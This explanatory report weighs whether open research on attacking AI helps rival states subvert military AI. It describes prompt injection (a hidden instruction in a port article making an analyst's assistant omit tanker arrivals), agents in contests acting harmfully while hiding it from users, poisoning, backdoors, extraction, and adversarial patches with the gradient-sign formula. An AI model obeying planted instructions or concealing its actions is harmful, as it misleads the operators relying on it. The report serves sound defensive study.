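# Does Published Research on Attacking and Reading AI Models Help Rival States Subvert Military AI?

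## What is counter-AI, and which published research could serve it?

A military reconnaissance drone can carry a recognition model, which is software that has learned from thousands of labelled pictures to tell one kind of object from another. If an army uses such a drone to find enemy armoured vehicles, the enemy can shoot the drone down or jam its radio link, as armies have done for years. The enemy can also corrupt the model's output without hacking anything, while the drone keeps flying and reporting. In 2025, a former CIA official who had led the agency's digital transformation imagined a case in The Cipher Brief in which a pattern on the vehicles, possibly invisible to people, causes the drone's vision system to classify them as civilian infrastructure.

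Counter-AI is deliberate action to make an opponent's AI system fail, mislead its operator or leak information, whatever method the attacker uses. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for proposals from the Pentagon's research agency, draws the same line using the example of a self-driving ground vehicle. Altering the numbers inside the vehicle's model so that it steers badly counts as an attack on the AI, even if the attacker got in by ordinary hacking, but taking direct control of the steering does not. Some people use the term more loosely. The former CIA official includes defending one's own models, and DARPA applies it to the tools American testers use to attack American systems.

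The techniques are the same whoever uses them, and many come from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, puts the field's output at thousands of papers between 2013 and 2020. Anyone can read most of this work, including the staff of a rival army or intelligence service. Whether they can use it to subvert another country's AI depends first on what that country has deployed.

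### Two kinds of model

A discriminative model sorts data into categories by giving each picture, radar return or radio signal a label, such as "tank" or "lorry". A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. People use it to summarise, draft and advise. They can also connect it to other software so that it can search files, send messages or run programs. A language model set up this way is called an agent.

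DARPA limited its call to discriminative models because it expected them to "see widespread use in near-term military systems". In slides with the same title as the call, Nathaniel Bastian (2025), the army officer managing the programme, showed two examples from press reporting on the war in Ukraine: a drone that identifies a target in live video and then attacks it, and a remotely operated gun turret that aims itself. As of late 2026, more is publicly known about platforms than about the recognition models inside them. The best-known platform is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data streams and intelligence for American commanders and speeds up targeting. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that its users doubled between January and September to over 100,000, and that the Pentagon's chief AI officer credited it with helping US forces strike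 13,000 targets in 38 days during the campaign against Iran. The chief AI officer did not say how much of that work was image recognition. More autonomous hardware is on the way, and Vincent (2026) described preparations for a new command devoted to it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Officials talk more freely about language models. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal to commercial models, offers Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel have used the portal, about 500,000 of them heavily, and that the department plans to spread such models across its secret and top-secret networks. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher figure, so the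 two counts probably measure different things. Language models already run on classified systems, including Maven, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

It is harder to tell how much these models do without a person in between. Harper cites an official's claim that staff had built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil, while another official told Vincent that he or she could not build agents there at all. The word "agent" may cover some fairly modest tools. The army has larger ambitions. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) described a task force that had "mapped out" a whole network-defence team made up of agents.

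Intelligence services say less about how they use AI. The US National Security Agency wants AI to greatly speed up the data sifting that now takes its analysts days or weeks, according to *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In 2024 the then heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 said that their agencies used AI to summarise, generate ideas and find key information in masses of data. Privacy International quotes that statement in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026) and infers from leaks and procurement notices that agencies probably also use AI to map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. This inference is plausible, though it comes from a campaign group.

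### The families of published findings

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misread it. The attacker changes only what the sensor sees or the file that reaches the model, and the model then misses a tank or labels it a bus. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019) compares this with the inflatable tanks that the Allies set out before D-Day. Those had to look like tanks because people were studying the photographs, whereas a few marks can be enough to fool a model.

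A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developer trained it to refuse, such as malicious code. The attacker controls only the prompt and is normally the one who receives the output.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a report and waits for someone else's model to process it. The instructions then make the model act against its operator's wishes. For example, an analyst's AI assistant might leave a paragraph out of a summary, or an agent with access to files might send one of them to the attacker.

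Data poisoning takes place earlier, when the attacker plants material in the data a model learns from. Nick Starck, David Bierbrauer and Paul Maxwell of the US Army Cyber Institute described a low-technology version in an article for the Modern War Institute. An army that expects surveillance paints red stars on its armoured vehicles in peacetime. The other side trains its recognition model on pictures of these vehicles, and the model learns to identify enemy vehicles by the star. When war begins, the army removes the stars, and it can also paint them on civilian lorries.

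A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger appears, which lets an attacker decide when the model fails. One way to install a backdoor is to poison the model's training data. Ordinary testing can easily miss it because the model performs normally without the trigger. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* discusses how the United States might use data poisoning and backdoors against its rivals, for instance to make an enemy drone misidentify American vehicles.

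Model extraction means learning what is inside a model by watching how it responds. The attacker sends inputs, records the outputs and uses the pairs to build a copy to practise on. Starck and his co-authors suggest that an attacker could probe a targeting system by driving out real vehicles of different types, one after another, to see which of them draw a reaction. This would be slow, and the attacker would lose vehicles. A related method, the inference attack, recovers facts about the training data. If a model has learned from secret photographs of a new weapon, the weapon's owner could use this method to discover that the other side has them.

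Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings, for example by finding which signals go with a given topic or with a refusal. Activation steering alters those signals while the model runs, which strengthens or suppresses the behaviour. Researchers do this work largely to understand models and make them safer. An attacker would need access to the model or a close copy, and could then learn where the model is weak, or directly influence its output if they could reach the running system.

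These families overlap in a real battlefield system. Bastian's slides mark eight places where an attacker could interfere with such a system, from the landscape in front of the sensors, through the data feeds and the training database, to the finished model. An attacker can change the landscape or stick a printed patch on a vehicle without breaking into the system, but must break in to reach the database, and an attacker who can do that could also use ordinary espionage and sabotage.

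### Four levels of access

Researchers classify attacks by how much of the target the attacker knows or can access. White-box access means full knowledge of a model, which *Security-First AI* (2025) takes to include its design, training data and parameters. The parameters are mostly weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so every attacker can get most of this knowledge. An attacker can also get most of it from a model that runs on equipment they hold. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (2022) points this out for customers' devices, and a captured drone could be the military equivalent.

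Grey-box access means knowing only part of how the model works, such as its design but not its weights. Black-box access means only being able to query the model, as a chatbot subscriber can. With hidden-box access, the attacker can neither query the model nor see its answers, and has to work from guesses about it. An army facing an enemy drone is usually in this position.

Writers use these terms differently. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) criticized the use of "black box" for attacks that allowed quite different amounts of access. The RAND report uses the term for an attacker with no access to the target, which is the hidden-box case.

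An attacker with no access to a model can still build a substitute, design an attack on that and hope it also works on the real one. When it does, the attack is said to transfer. Zhang and colleagues measured transfer on a small image-recognition network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard research set of tiny pictures in ten categories. They tested attacks with five different levels of knowledge about the network.

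| What the attacker knew | Network's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

The attack was ten percentage points less effective when the attacker had no inside knowledge of the model. It lost another two points when the researchers also blurred the substitute model's training images to imitate an enemy with different sensors. So keeping the model's details secret gave this network very little protection.

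However, the result comes from a toy model and assumes an attacker who could change the pixels directly. Zhang and colleagues warn that other models may give different numbers. An army in the field would have to paint a pattern on its vehicle, and the pattern would have to work in rain, in glare and from angles the army did not choose. In its call, DARPA likewise criticizes much of the literature for assuming control over the inputs and full access to the weights without explaining how an enemy would get either.

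### What the two sides disagree about

People who worry about publication think each paper could help a rival attack AI systems. Finding a weakness takes skilled people and time, but once it is published, any reader can learn it without repeating that work. Because attacks transfer between models, it may also work on military models that its discoverers never saw. People usually defend publishing software flaws on the grounds that the maker can then repair them, but that argument may be weaker here. Comiter argued in 2019 that these attacks exploit limits in the learning methods themselves, which nobody could yet fix. The Forge, an Australian defence journal, warns that states and other groups can easily exploit the weakness against military systems, although it does not blame publication for that. There are also signs that rivals are interested in this research. A 2024 study by Chinese military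 researchers, described by Defense One (2025), lists data pollution, backdoors and adversarial attacks among its techniques.

Defenders of openness answer that secrecy leaves a country's own systems untested. A capable rival can find the weaknesses for itself, since, as Breaking Defense (2019) put it, "no nation has a monopoly on math". A country that silences its researchers would then lose their help in finding its own systems' faults while denying its rival little. Bastian told DARPA in 2025 that nobody had a well-developed way of checking the AI-enabled battlefield systems already in use. He proposed a red team, a group authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses, which would keep adopting new techniques as researchers produced them.

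A red team does not strictly need those techniques to be public, and the positions are closest to agreement on this point. In *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, Waltzman and Szayna (2019) called for red teams, more research and a confidential channel for reporting flaws. The objection is that such a channel reaches only the people its managers think to include, while a published paper also reaches the contractor or allied army that turns out to have the same fault.

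Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful than Comiter about repair. They write that once defenders have detected an attack, updating the model against that particular example is often trivial. The two claims are compatible, because a patch for one pattern does nothing about the next, but they suggest different answers to whether a published warning helps the defender in time. It is also uncertain whether laboratory attacks would work on a battlefield. DARPA's *SABER*, the public summary of Bastian's programme, states that nobody had practically demonstrated them in operational settings and that the risks "remain largely unknown".

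## Is a jailbreak the same as subverting a rival's AI system?

A jailbreak is usually not the same as subverting a rival's AI system. Suppose a foreign intelligence officer opens an ordinary account with an American chatbot and talks the model into writing malicious code. The officer now has code that may later harm someone, but no American system has stopped working. An American analyst's copy of the model behaves as it did before. To subvert that copy, the officer would have to make it fail, mislead the analyst or leak information, normally without being able to type anything into it.

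Public debate often treats misuse and subversion as one threat, but they differ in almost every respect:

| | Misuse | Subversion |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | An outsider |
| Victim | Whoever the output later harms | The operator, and anyone who relies on the system |
| Channel | The attacker's own prompts | Documents, web pages, sensor readings or training data that the system takes in |
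| Aim | Forbidden help from a working model | A failure, a misled operator or a leak |
| What counts as success | The model produces usable material that its developer trained it to refuse | The system acts against its operator's wishes, preferably without the operator noticing |

Bruce Draper, who ran GARD, DARPA's programme for defending AI systems against deception, distinguished misusing a working AI system from making one fail in a 2023 interview, the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*. Asked whether GARD also looked at dangerous uses of AI, he replied that OpenAI had worried about "how their system could be used when it was operating correctly", which he thought was a matter for regulators and policy experts. GARD was concerned with adversaries who defeat an AI "so that it doesn't do what it's supposed to do". Earlier in the interview he had given the example of a company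 whose software used AI to detect malware. As he recalled, malware makers worked out how to fool the detector and then attacked the company's customers.

Jailbreaks don't fit Draper's wording neatly, because a model that provides what its developer trained it to refuse is not operating quite correctly either. The cases are easier to sort by who the victim is. In a jailbreak, the developer's rule fails, but the user gets what they asked for.

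The difference also shows in how companies sell their models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model offered under two names. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for it. An army might reasonably want the looser version for its own cyber specialists. Tighter safeguards against misuse would do little to stop an enemy from planting a false instruction in a report that the model reads.

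Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 of this model reports on the two threats separately and shows improvement against only one. Version 5.1 refused 85.71% of the malicious computer tasks that testers gave it as users, the same share as version 5. When attackers used planted instructions and had up to 15 tries, they succeeded in 6.5% of cases against version 5 and 1.0% against version 5.1.

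### An instruction inside a report

Misuse and subversion are most alike in prompt injection. Like a jailbreak, it relies on wording, but it harms the person using the model. Researchers often call this "indirect" prompt injection or agent hijacking.

Suppose an analyst follows shipping at a foreign port, using a language model that can search a collection of news stories, social media posts and intercepted emails. The foreign navy does not know what software she uses, but it can guess that someone's software reads the local press. It gets a dull article about harbour fees onto a local website and includes an instruction for any AI that reads the page to leave tanker arrivals out of its summary. The navy can format the instruction so that human readers do not see it.

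The next morning the analyst asks for a summary of the overnight news from the port. The software finds the article along with forty others and combines them with her question and the developer's standing instructions into one long text for the model. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, traces the problem to this step. Current agents generally have to combine trusted instructions and outside data in a single input, so an attacker can write data that works as an instruction. Older kinds of software have had the same flaw.

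If the attack works, the analyst gets a fluent summary that doesn't mention tankers. She has no particular reason to check it, because it was meant to save her from reading forty articles.

Researchers have tested something very close to this in an office setting. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that checks a user's inbox for urgent messages. A fake marketing email contains instructions to mark another message, one with a critical deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. In a successful attack, the agent did both and gave the user an ordinary-looking list. Most agents keep a log of their actions that would reveal this, but the logs are too long and complicated for people to realistically check.

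How much further an attacker could get depends on what the assistant can do. An agent that can send messages could leak files, but not from a secret network with no outside connection. Even on such a network, an attacker could still get the assistant to leave something out of a summary. An intelligence service cannot protect itself by keeping outside material away from its models, because collecting what the enemy writes is a large part of its job.

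The navy in this example never sees the summary, so it cannot tell whether the assistant found the article and, if so, whether it followed the instruction. It would be unwise to plan an operation that depends on the attack having worked.

### Making a model refuse

An enemy could also use a model's misuse safeguards against its operator. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and some add classifiers, separate programs that scan an exchange and step in if it looks dangerous. Neither safeguard can reliably identify who wrote a given passage. If an enemy hides text that resembles a request for help with a biological weapon in an otherwise ordinary document, an assistant might decline to translate the document. The attack can work without the model obeying any instruction, because the safeguard is responding as it normally would to material its developer did not have in mind.

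Safeguards already misfire without an attack. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced version 5, warned that the new safeguards would "sometimes catch harmless requests", although they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. When they trigger, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, so the user gets a weaker answer rather than none. In prompt-injection tests of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that about half of the coding runs were switched to the older model. The attackers in those tests were trying to cause harmful actions, not to force the switch. An enemy who wanted the switch could presumably cause it more often, and might be satisfied with making a weaker model read that day's intercepts.

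A refusal is much easier to notice than an omission, and the analyst who sees one can open the document herself. The attack would probably do more damage in a system that works through thousands of documents unattended, or when somebody needs an answer within minutes. The operator could loosen the safeguards for trusted staff, but that would also make misuse easier for a disloyal employee. It is hard to say how reliable the attack would be, because the contests and government tests described below counted agents that did something harmful, not agents that stopped working.

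### What carries over from jailbreak research

A jailbreak can subvert a rival's AI system if the attacker can log in to it. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil has so many users that spies will eventually have access to some accounts, either their own or ones whose passwords they have stolen. A spy could then try to get a model to reveal information it is supposed to withhold. Published jailbreak research applies almost directly here, though the attacker must first recruit someone or steal a password.

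When an attacker cannot log in to the target system, the general techniques of jailbreaking carry over better than the measured success rates. Jailbreaks and prompt injections both depend on wording that makes a model set aside earlier instructions, and *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attacks tailored to a defence could get past defences against either.

The success rates of the two routes can differ greatly. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, reported on a public contest that tested both routes against 22 models in 44 realistic scenarios. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get the models to break their operators' rules. Attacks that entrants typed in as users succeeded 5.7% of the time, while attacks that they planted in outside material succeeded 27.1% of the time. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where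 typed attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and planted attacks 36.8%. For leaks of confidential information, the rates were 7.8% and 29.8%. This is only a rough comparison because the mix of tasks differed between the routes. Still, the overall success rate of 12.7% averages two quite different risks.

OpenAI's tests support this. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the company reported in August 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, generated by an AI that OpenAI had trained to find them. It failed on 3.77% of planted instructions, about 75 times as often. Perhaps developers have trained their models more to resist hostile users than to resist instructions planted in documents. Planted instructions may also be harder to defend against, because an agent has to act on outside material to be useful.

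Better resistance to jailbreaks is therefore only weak evidence that a model will resist planted documents. OpenAI describes its later model GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol. That helps against misuse, but an army would need a separate test to learn how the model handles enemy documents.

Jailbreak results carry over least to the recognition models in drones and vehicles, because these models take no instructions for a prompt to override. In DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a prospective bidder asked whether experience red-teaming language models would still count if the tactics or the way of thinking about threats were transferable. DARPA answered that there was "likely some relevance", which seems about right for such general skills.

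### How often planted instructions work

In January 2025, CAISI published one of the first careful government measurements of agent hijacking. It tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated environments in which an agent handles office work, travel, messages or banking. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task and encounters data containing instructions for a malicious one.

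The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and red teamers from its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments. This transfer matters for military systems because an enemy would seldom know exactly how an analyst's assistant was set up.

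Repeated tries also helped the attacker, raising the average success rate across five malicious tasks from 57% on a single try to 80% when CAISI allowed 25. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files, and success rates varied widely between them.

Later models have resisted attacks much better. The 2026 study by Dziemian and colleagues drew on a three-week contest run by the security company Gray Swan, with support from AI companies and both government institutes. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To win, an entrant had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, leave any sign of it out of its reply to the user. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

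These percentages count all failed attempts, including those by beginners, so they can make a model look safer than it would be against a determined attacker. Only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but attackers still succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. An intelligence service that needs to succeed only once would care more about the second figure.

However, the contest gave entrants help that an enemy would rarely have. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and saw how the agent responded. The researchers regard their success rates as an upper limit for attacks that get only one turn. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, which probably made the models look somewhat weaker. In a later comparison, 35% of a set of proven attacks worked on Kimi K2, a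 Chinese model, without such reasoning, and 30% worked with it.

The organisers published 95 successful attacks on Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, none of which had worked on any closed model. They gave each company the attacks on its own models and gave the two government institutes everything. A rival who reads the paper learns the success rates and the general types of attack, but gets few of the texts that worked.

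Chinese models have the same weakness, some to a greater degree. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek remained easier to hijack than the leading American ones. In some of CAISI's tests, they were more easily tricked into running malware or sending out users' login details.

By September 2026 Gray Swan had turned attacks from its contests into a standard test of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Anthropic published these results, which give the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of tries:

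| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Attacks succeeded within 15 tries 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. These rates matter for the Pentagon because the models on GenAI.mil come from Anthropic's competitors. But as far as Anthropic knows, Gray Swan tested the public versions, not the Pentagon's own installation.

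A fixed collection of attacks also becomes outdated. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported that its failure rate on Gray Swan's test was 2.0% after 15 tries. In September the rate was 4.8%, probably mostly because Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its results. The rate could be higher still against a capable enemy who writes new attacks for a particular model, as it was when CAISI did this in 2025.

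More tries do not guarantee success, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan test, a very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If each try had had an independent 4.7% chance of success, a hundred tries would have succeeded more than 99% of the time. Some targets are evidently easier to break than others, and an enemy who cannot see the results would not know which kind it was facing.

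Operators can add defences around the model. Anthropic uses one program to check outside material for planted instructions before the model acts on it, and another to block dangerous actions afterwards. VentureBeat reported that, against an attacker that adapted its methods, safeguards cut the success rate of single attacks on Opus 4.8 in coding work from 7.03% to 2.09%. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios when Anthropic tested browser agents running on the newer Opus 5. It also noted OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

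Such defences may suit a company better than an intelligence service. Blocking dangerous actions helps when the attacker wants an agent to send files or run a program. But the analyst's assistant can do harm by leaving the tankers out of a summary, which involves no dangerous action to block. She would be protected only if the first program spotted the instruction in the article or the model ignored it.

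## How do attacks on machine vision work, and do they work in the field?

To fool a recognition model in a drone or a vehicle, an enemy has to change what the camera records, because the model takes no instructions that could be hidden in a document. The model receives a picture as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel and computes a score for each possible label. The attacker looks for changes that push the right label's score below a wrong label's, or below the minimum needed to report a detection.

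### Why small changes can fool a model

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight, adds up the results and reports a tank if the total is above zero. Suppose the picture has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and the weights have an average size of 0.01, ignoring their signs. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01, which is about two and a half of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital photograph and a change few people would notice.

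The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001 on average, but all 10,000 changes push the same way:

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

A tank that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, and the model no longer reports it. Random noise of the same strength would barely change the score, because most of the changes would cancel out. If all the weights were the same size, noise would typically move the score by about 0.01, a hundredth as much as the attack does. A model can therefore cope well with grainy pictures and still fail on one altered by an attacker.

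Modern recognition models are neural networks, which are not linear, but they often behave almost linearly when the changes are small. The attacker also needs a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. Developers already have one, called the loss, which they reduce during training. The attacker tries to increase it:

maximise L(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here L is the loss, x is the original picture, y is the correct label and δ is the change to the picture. The limit ε (epsilon) is the most any one pixel may change.

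It is hard to find the best possible δ, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published a shortcut in 2014, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker first calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if each pixel became brighter. Every pixel then moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓL)

In the linear example, this produces the change worked out above. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. Zhang and colleagues used the single-step method in their tests on the small CIFAR-10 network. An attacker needs the model's weights to calculate the gradient exactly. Without them, the attacker has to use a substitute model and hope that the attack transfers.

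### From pixels to printed patches

An attacker who can alter individual pixels has usually already broken into the other side's network. Without that access, an army must change the physical scene instead.

An attacker who uses a physical patch doesn't try to hide it. The patch covers only part of the picture, but the attacker can change that part as much as they like. They compute the pattern in much the same way as before, except that they test it on many simulated views in which the patch is larger or smaller, rotated, brighter or dimmer. The pattern has to work reasonably well in all of them because the attacker cannot choose where the enemy's camera will be.

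Distance is a particular problem because the pattern works through its details, and from far away several details blur into a single pixel. An oblique view squashes the pattern, glare washes it out, and dusk hides its texture. Printers cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, and different cameras process colours differently. A thermal camera records heat, so a pattern that relies on colour may not show up.

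Designers can allow for some of this in advance, for instance by penalising unprintable colours and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that moderate smoothing worked best in digital tests. It lowered a detector's confidence by about 80%, compared with 33% for no smoothing and 47% for heavy smoothing. They also simulated rain, fog and snow while designing their patches, but this made the patches lower the detector's confidence by less.

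### RAND's Jeep in the desert

RAND's study, published in December 2022, examined whether such attacks would help an army hide something valuable. In its scenario, American forces search for an enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. AI sifts the data and people check what it finds. The researchers studied only ways of hiding the asset and left decoys for later work.

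To test the cameras, researchers drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They attached patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route. They had designed the patches with full knowledge of the three target recognition models, which is the best case for an attacker.

Patches inserted digitally into pictures cut detection rates to nearly zero. Outdoors, the patches had some effect at low altitude. At 100 feet (30 metres), two of the models detected the Jeep as two separate objects. Above roughly that height, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer capture the patterns clearly.

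Zhang and colleagues concluded that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at the distances from which surveillance aircraft operate, which is too large for any vehicle to carry. They added that even if a patch fooled the model in 99% of video frames, the model would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. This second argument is weaker because it assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the gaps between sightings could be much longer.

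The Jeep test was also small. None of the models had a category for Jeeps, two were not designed for desert conditions, and one often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a patch. And while a surveillance aircraft can stay far away, a small attack drone has to approach its target, so the pattern grows larger in its camera.

For radar, the researchers simulated corner reflectors, which are cheap metal shapes that bounce radar signals back strongly. They measured the model by mean average precision, a score that combines finding objects with naming them correctly. The score fell from 57% to 32% when they added a foot-wide reflector to the centre of each vehicle. Reflectors scattered at random made no difference. When the researchers retrained the model on images with reflectors, its score recovered to 56%. A reflector also makes a bright spot on the radar image, which draws attention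 to a vehicle that someone wants to hide.

An attacker who fools the camera may still have to fool the radar, but having several sensors helps only if the software combines their readings sensibly. The study illustrates this with an accident that involved no attacker. In 2018 an Uber test car with cameras, radar and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software changed its classification of her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash, and each time it discarded the record of her movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path.

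Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies, and that ordinary methods can be cheaper and more effective, but they warned that this could change. They advised the Pentagon to follow the literature and reproduce new attacks because, unlike with cyberattacks, researchers publish most developments in this field openly. They could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the researchers had picked their best examples. A rival who relies on the same papers would also have trouble reproducing those attacks.

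### Outdoor tests in 2026

Many recent tests that researchers call "physical" use miniature models. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of about 66% to 73% with camouflage on a 1:18 scale model car, roughly 10% lower than in simulation. For *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), researchers projected patterns onto 3D-printed scenes in near darkness. Such experiments can show that a pattern still works when photographed, but not that it would work on a real vehicle in sunlight and at a distance.

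A Chinese team has tried a full-size car. Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, wrapped a Peugeot 307 in film printed with a crafted pattern and photographed it outdoors from several directions, with the following results:

| Detector | Plain car missed | Camouflaged car missed |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.87% | 17.00% |
| YOLOv8 | 4.66% | 10.50% |
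| YOLO11 | 4.39% | 7.35% |
| RT-DETR | 0.00% | 2.50% |
| SSD | 14.10% | 12.70% |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.60% | 10.40% |

In simulation, the camouflage raised the miss rate of YOLOv5, part of the widely used YOLO family of detectors, from 29% to 60%. It lost much of that effect on the real car, and the newer versions of YOLO were harder to fool. This is partly because the team had designed the pattern against an older version, YOLOv3, and for a different model of car, so they had to stretch it to fit the Peugeot.

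Two of the detectors missed the camouflaged car less often than the plain one. The two sets of photographs were taken about a week apart, so differences in light or camera position may have shifted the results by a few percentage points. If so, the camouflage may not have caused the small increases in miss rate for YOLO11 and RT-DETR. The increase for YOLOv5 is harder to explain this way, although its miss rate was only 7.6% in pictures taken between late afternoon and dusk.

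Di and colleagues also took 26 pictures of the car from a drone, and detectors labelled it a snowboard, a bottle or a mobile phone. They argue that overhead views are especially vulnerable because the patterned roof fills the picture while the wheels and grille are hidden. That is plausible, but the detectors were trained on a general collection of photographs, with no extra training on aerial views, so they might have mislabelled a plain car from above too.

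Woo and Lee got stronger results from above with a detector trained on overhead pictures of cars. They put a printed poster, a little over a metre long, on the roofs of cars and filmed them from a ten-storey building, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. In the street below the building, the detector's confidence that it was seeing a vehicle fell to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. In a car park filmed by the drone, it fell to 21%, 51% and 75% of normal in three tests. An operator who had set the detector to report only confident matches would probably miss the car in the 21% test but might still see the one in the 75% test.

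Woo and Lee also tried laying strips on the ground around the car. The strips reduced confidence more than the roof poster in digital tests but less outdoors, perhaps because the viewpoint and small placement errors changed how they lined up with the car. So an attacker who chose a design by its digital results could easily pick the wrong one.

The posters worked at up to twice the height at which RAND's patches had failed, so 30 metres is not a fixed limit. But Woo and Lee knew everything about the detector, an old YOLOv3 model, and tested only three cars. Di and colleagues tested their pattern on detectors it was not designed for. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show how much knowing the detector mattered, but an army would be closer to Di and colleagues' position.

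The best recent demonstration against real products targeted drones that follow a moving subject by camera. *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026) reports that researchers drew three popular consumer models close enough to catch with a net gun or to crash. The researchers told the manufacturers, including the Chinese company DJI, about the weakness. The demonstration was much closer to field use than a test on stored photographs, but a consumer drone designed to film its owner is an easier target than a military system with several sensors.

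### What the laboratory leaves out

The assumption that attackers control the inputs and know the weights explains only part of the gap between laboratory and battlefield. Bastian adds in his slides that most academic work ignores both physically feasible attacks and the system around the model.

The full call for proposals from Bastian's programme, SABER, treats earlier results as an upper limit that attacks may or may not reach in practice. In the field, the light and weather change, both the camera and its target may be moving, and the sensor processes the image before the model receives it. A military system also combines data from different kinds of sensors and uses new data to update its models, so a pattern that works against one model may later face a different one.

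These protections vary between systems. Bastian's slides list cameras, thermal sensors, satellite navigation, lidar and radar for the self-driving ground vehicle that SABER will test. The drone has a camera and perhaps a thermal sensor, so an attacker has far fewer sensors to fool. Armies are also likely to buy small, cheap drones in larger numbers than other systems.

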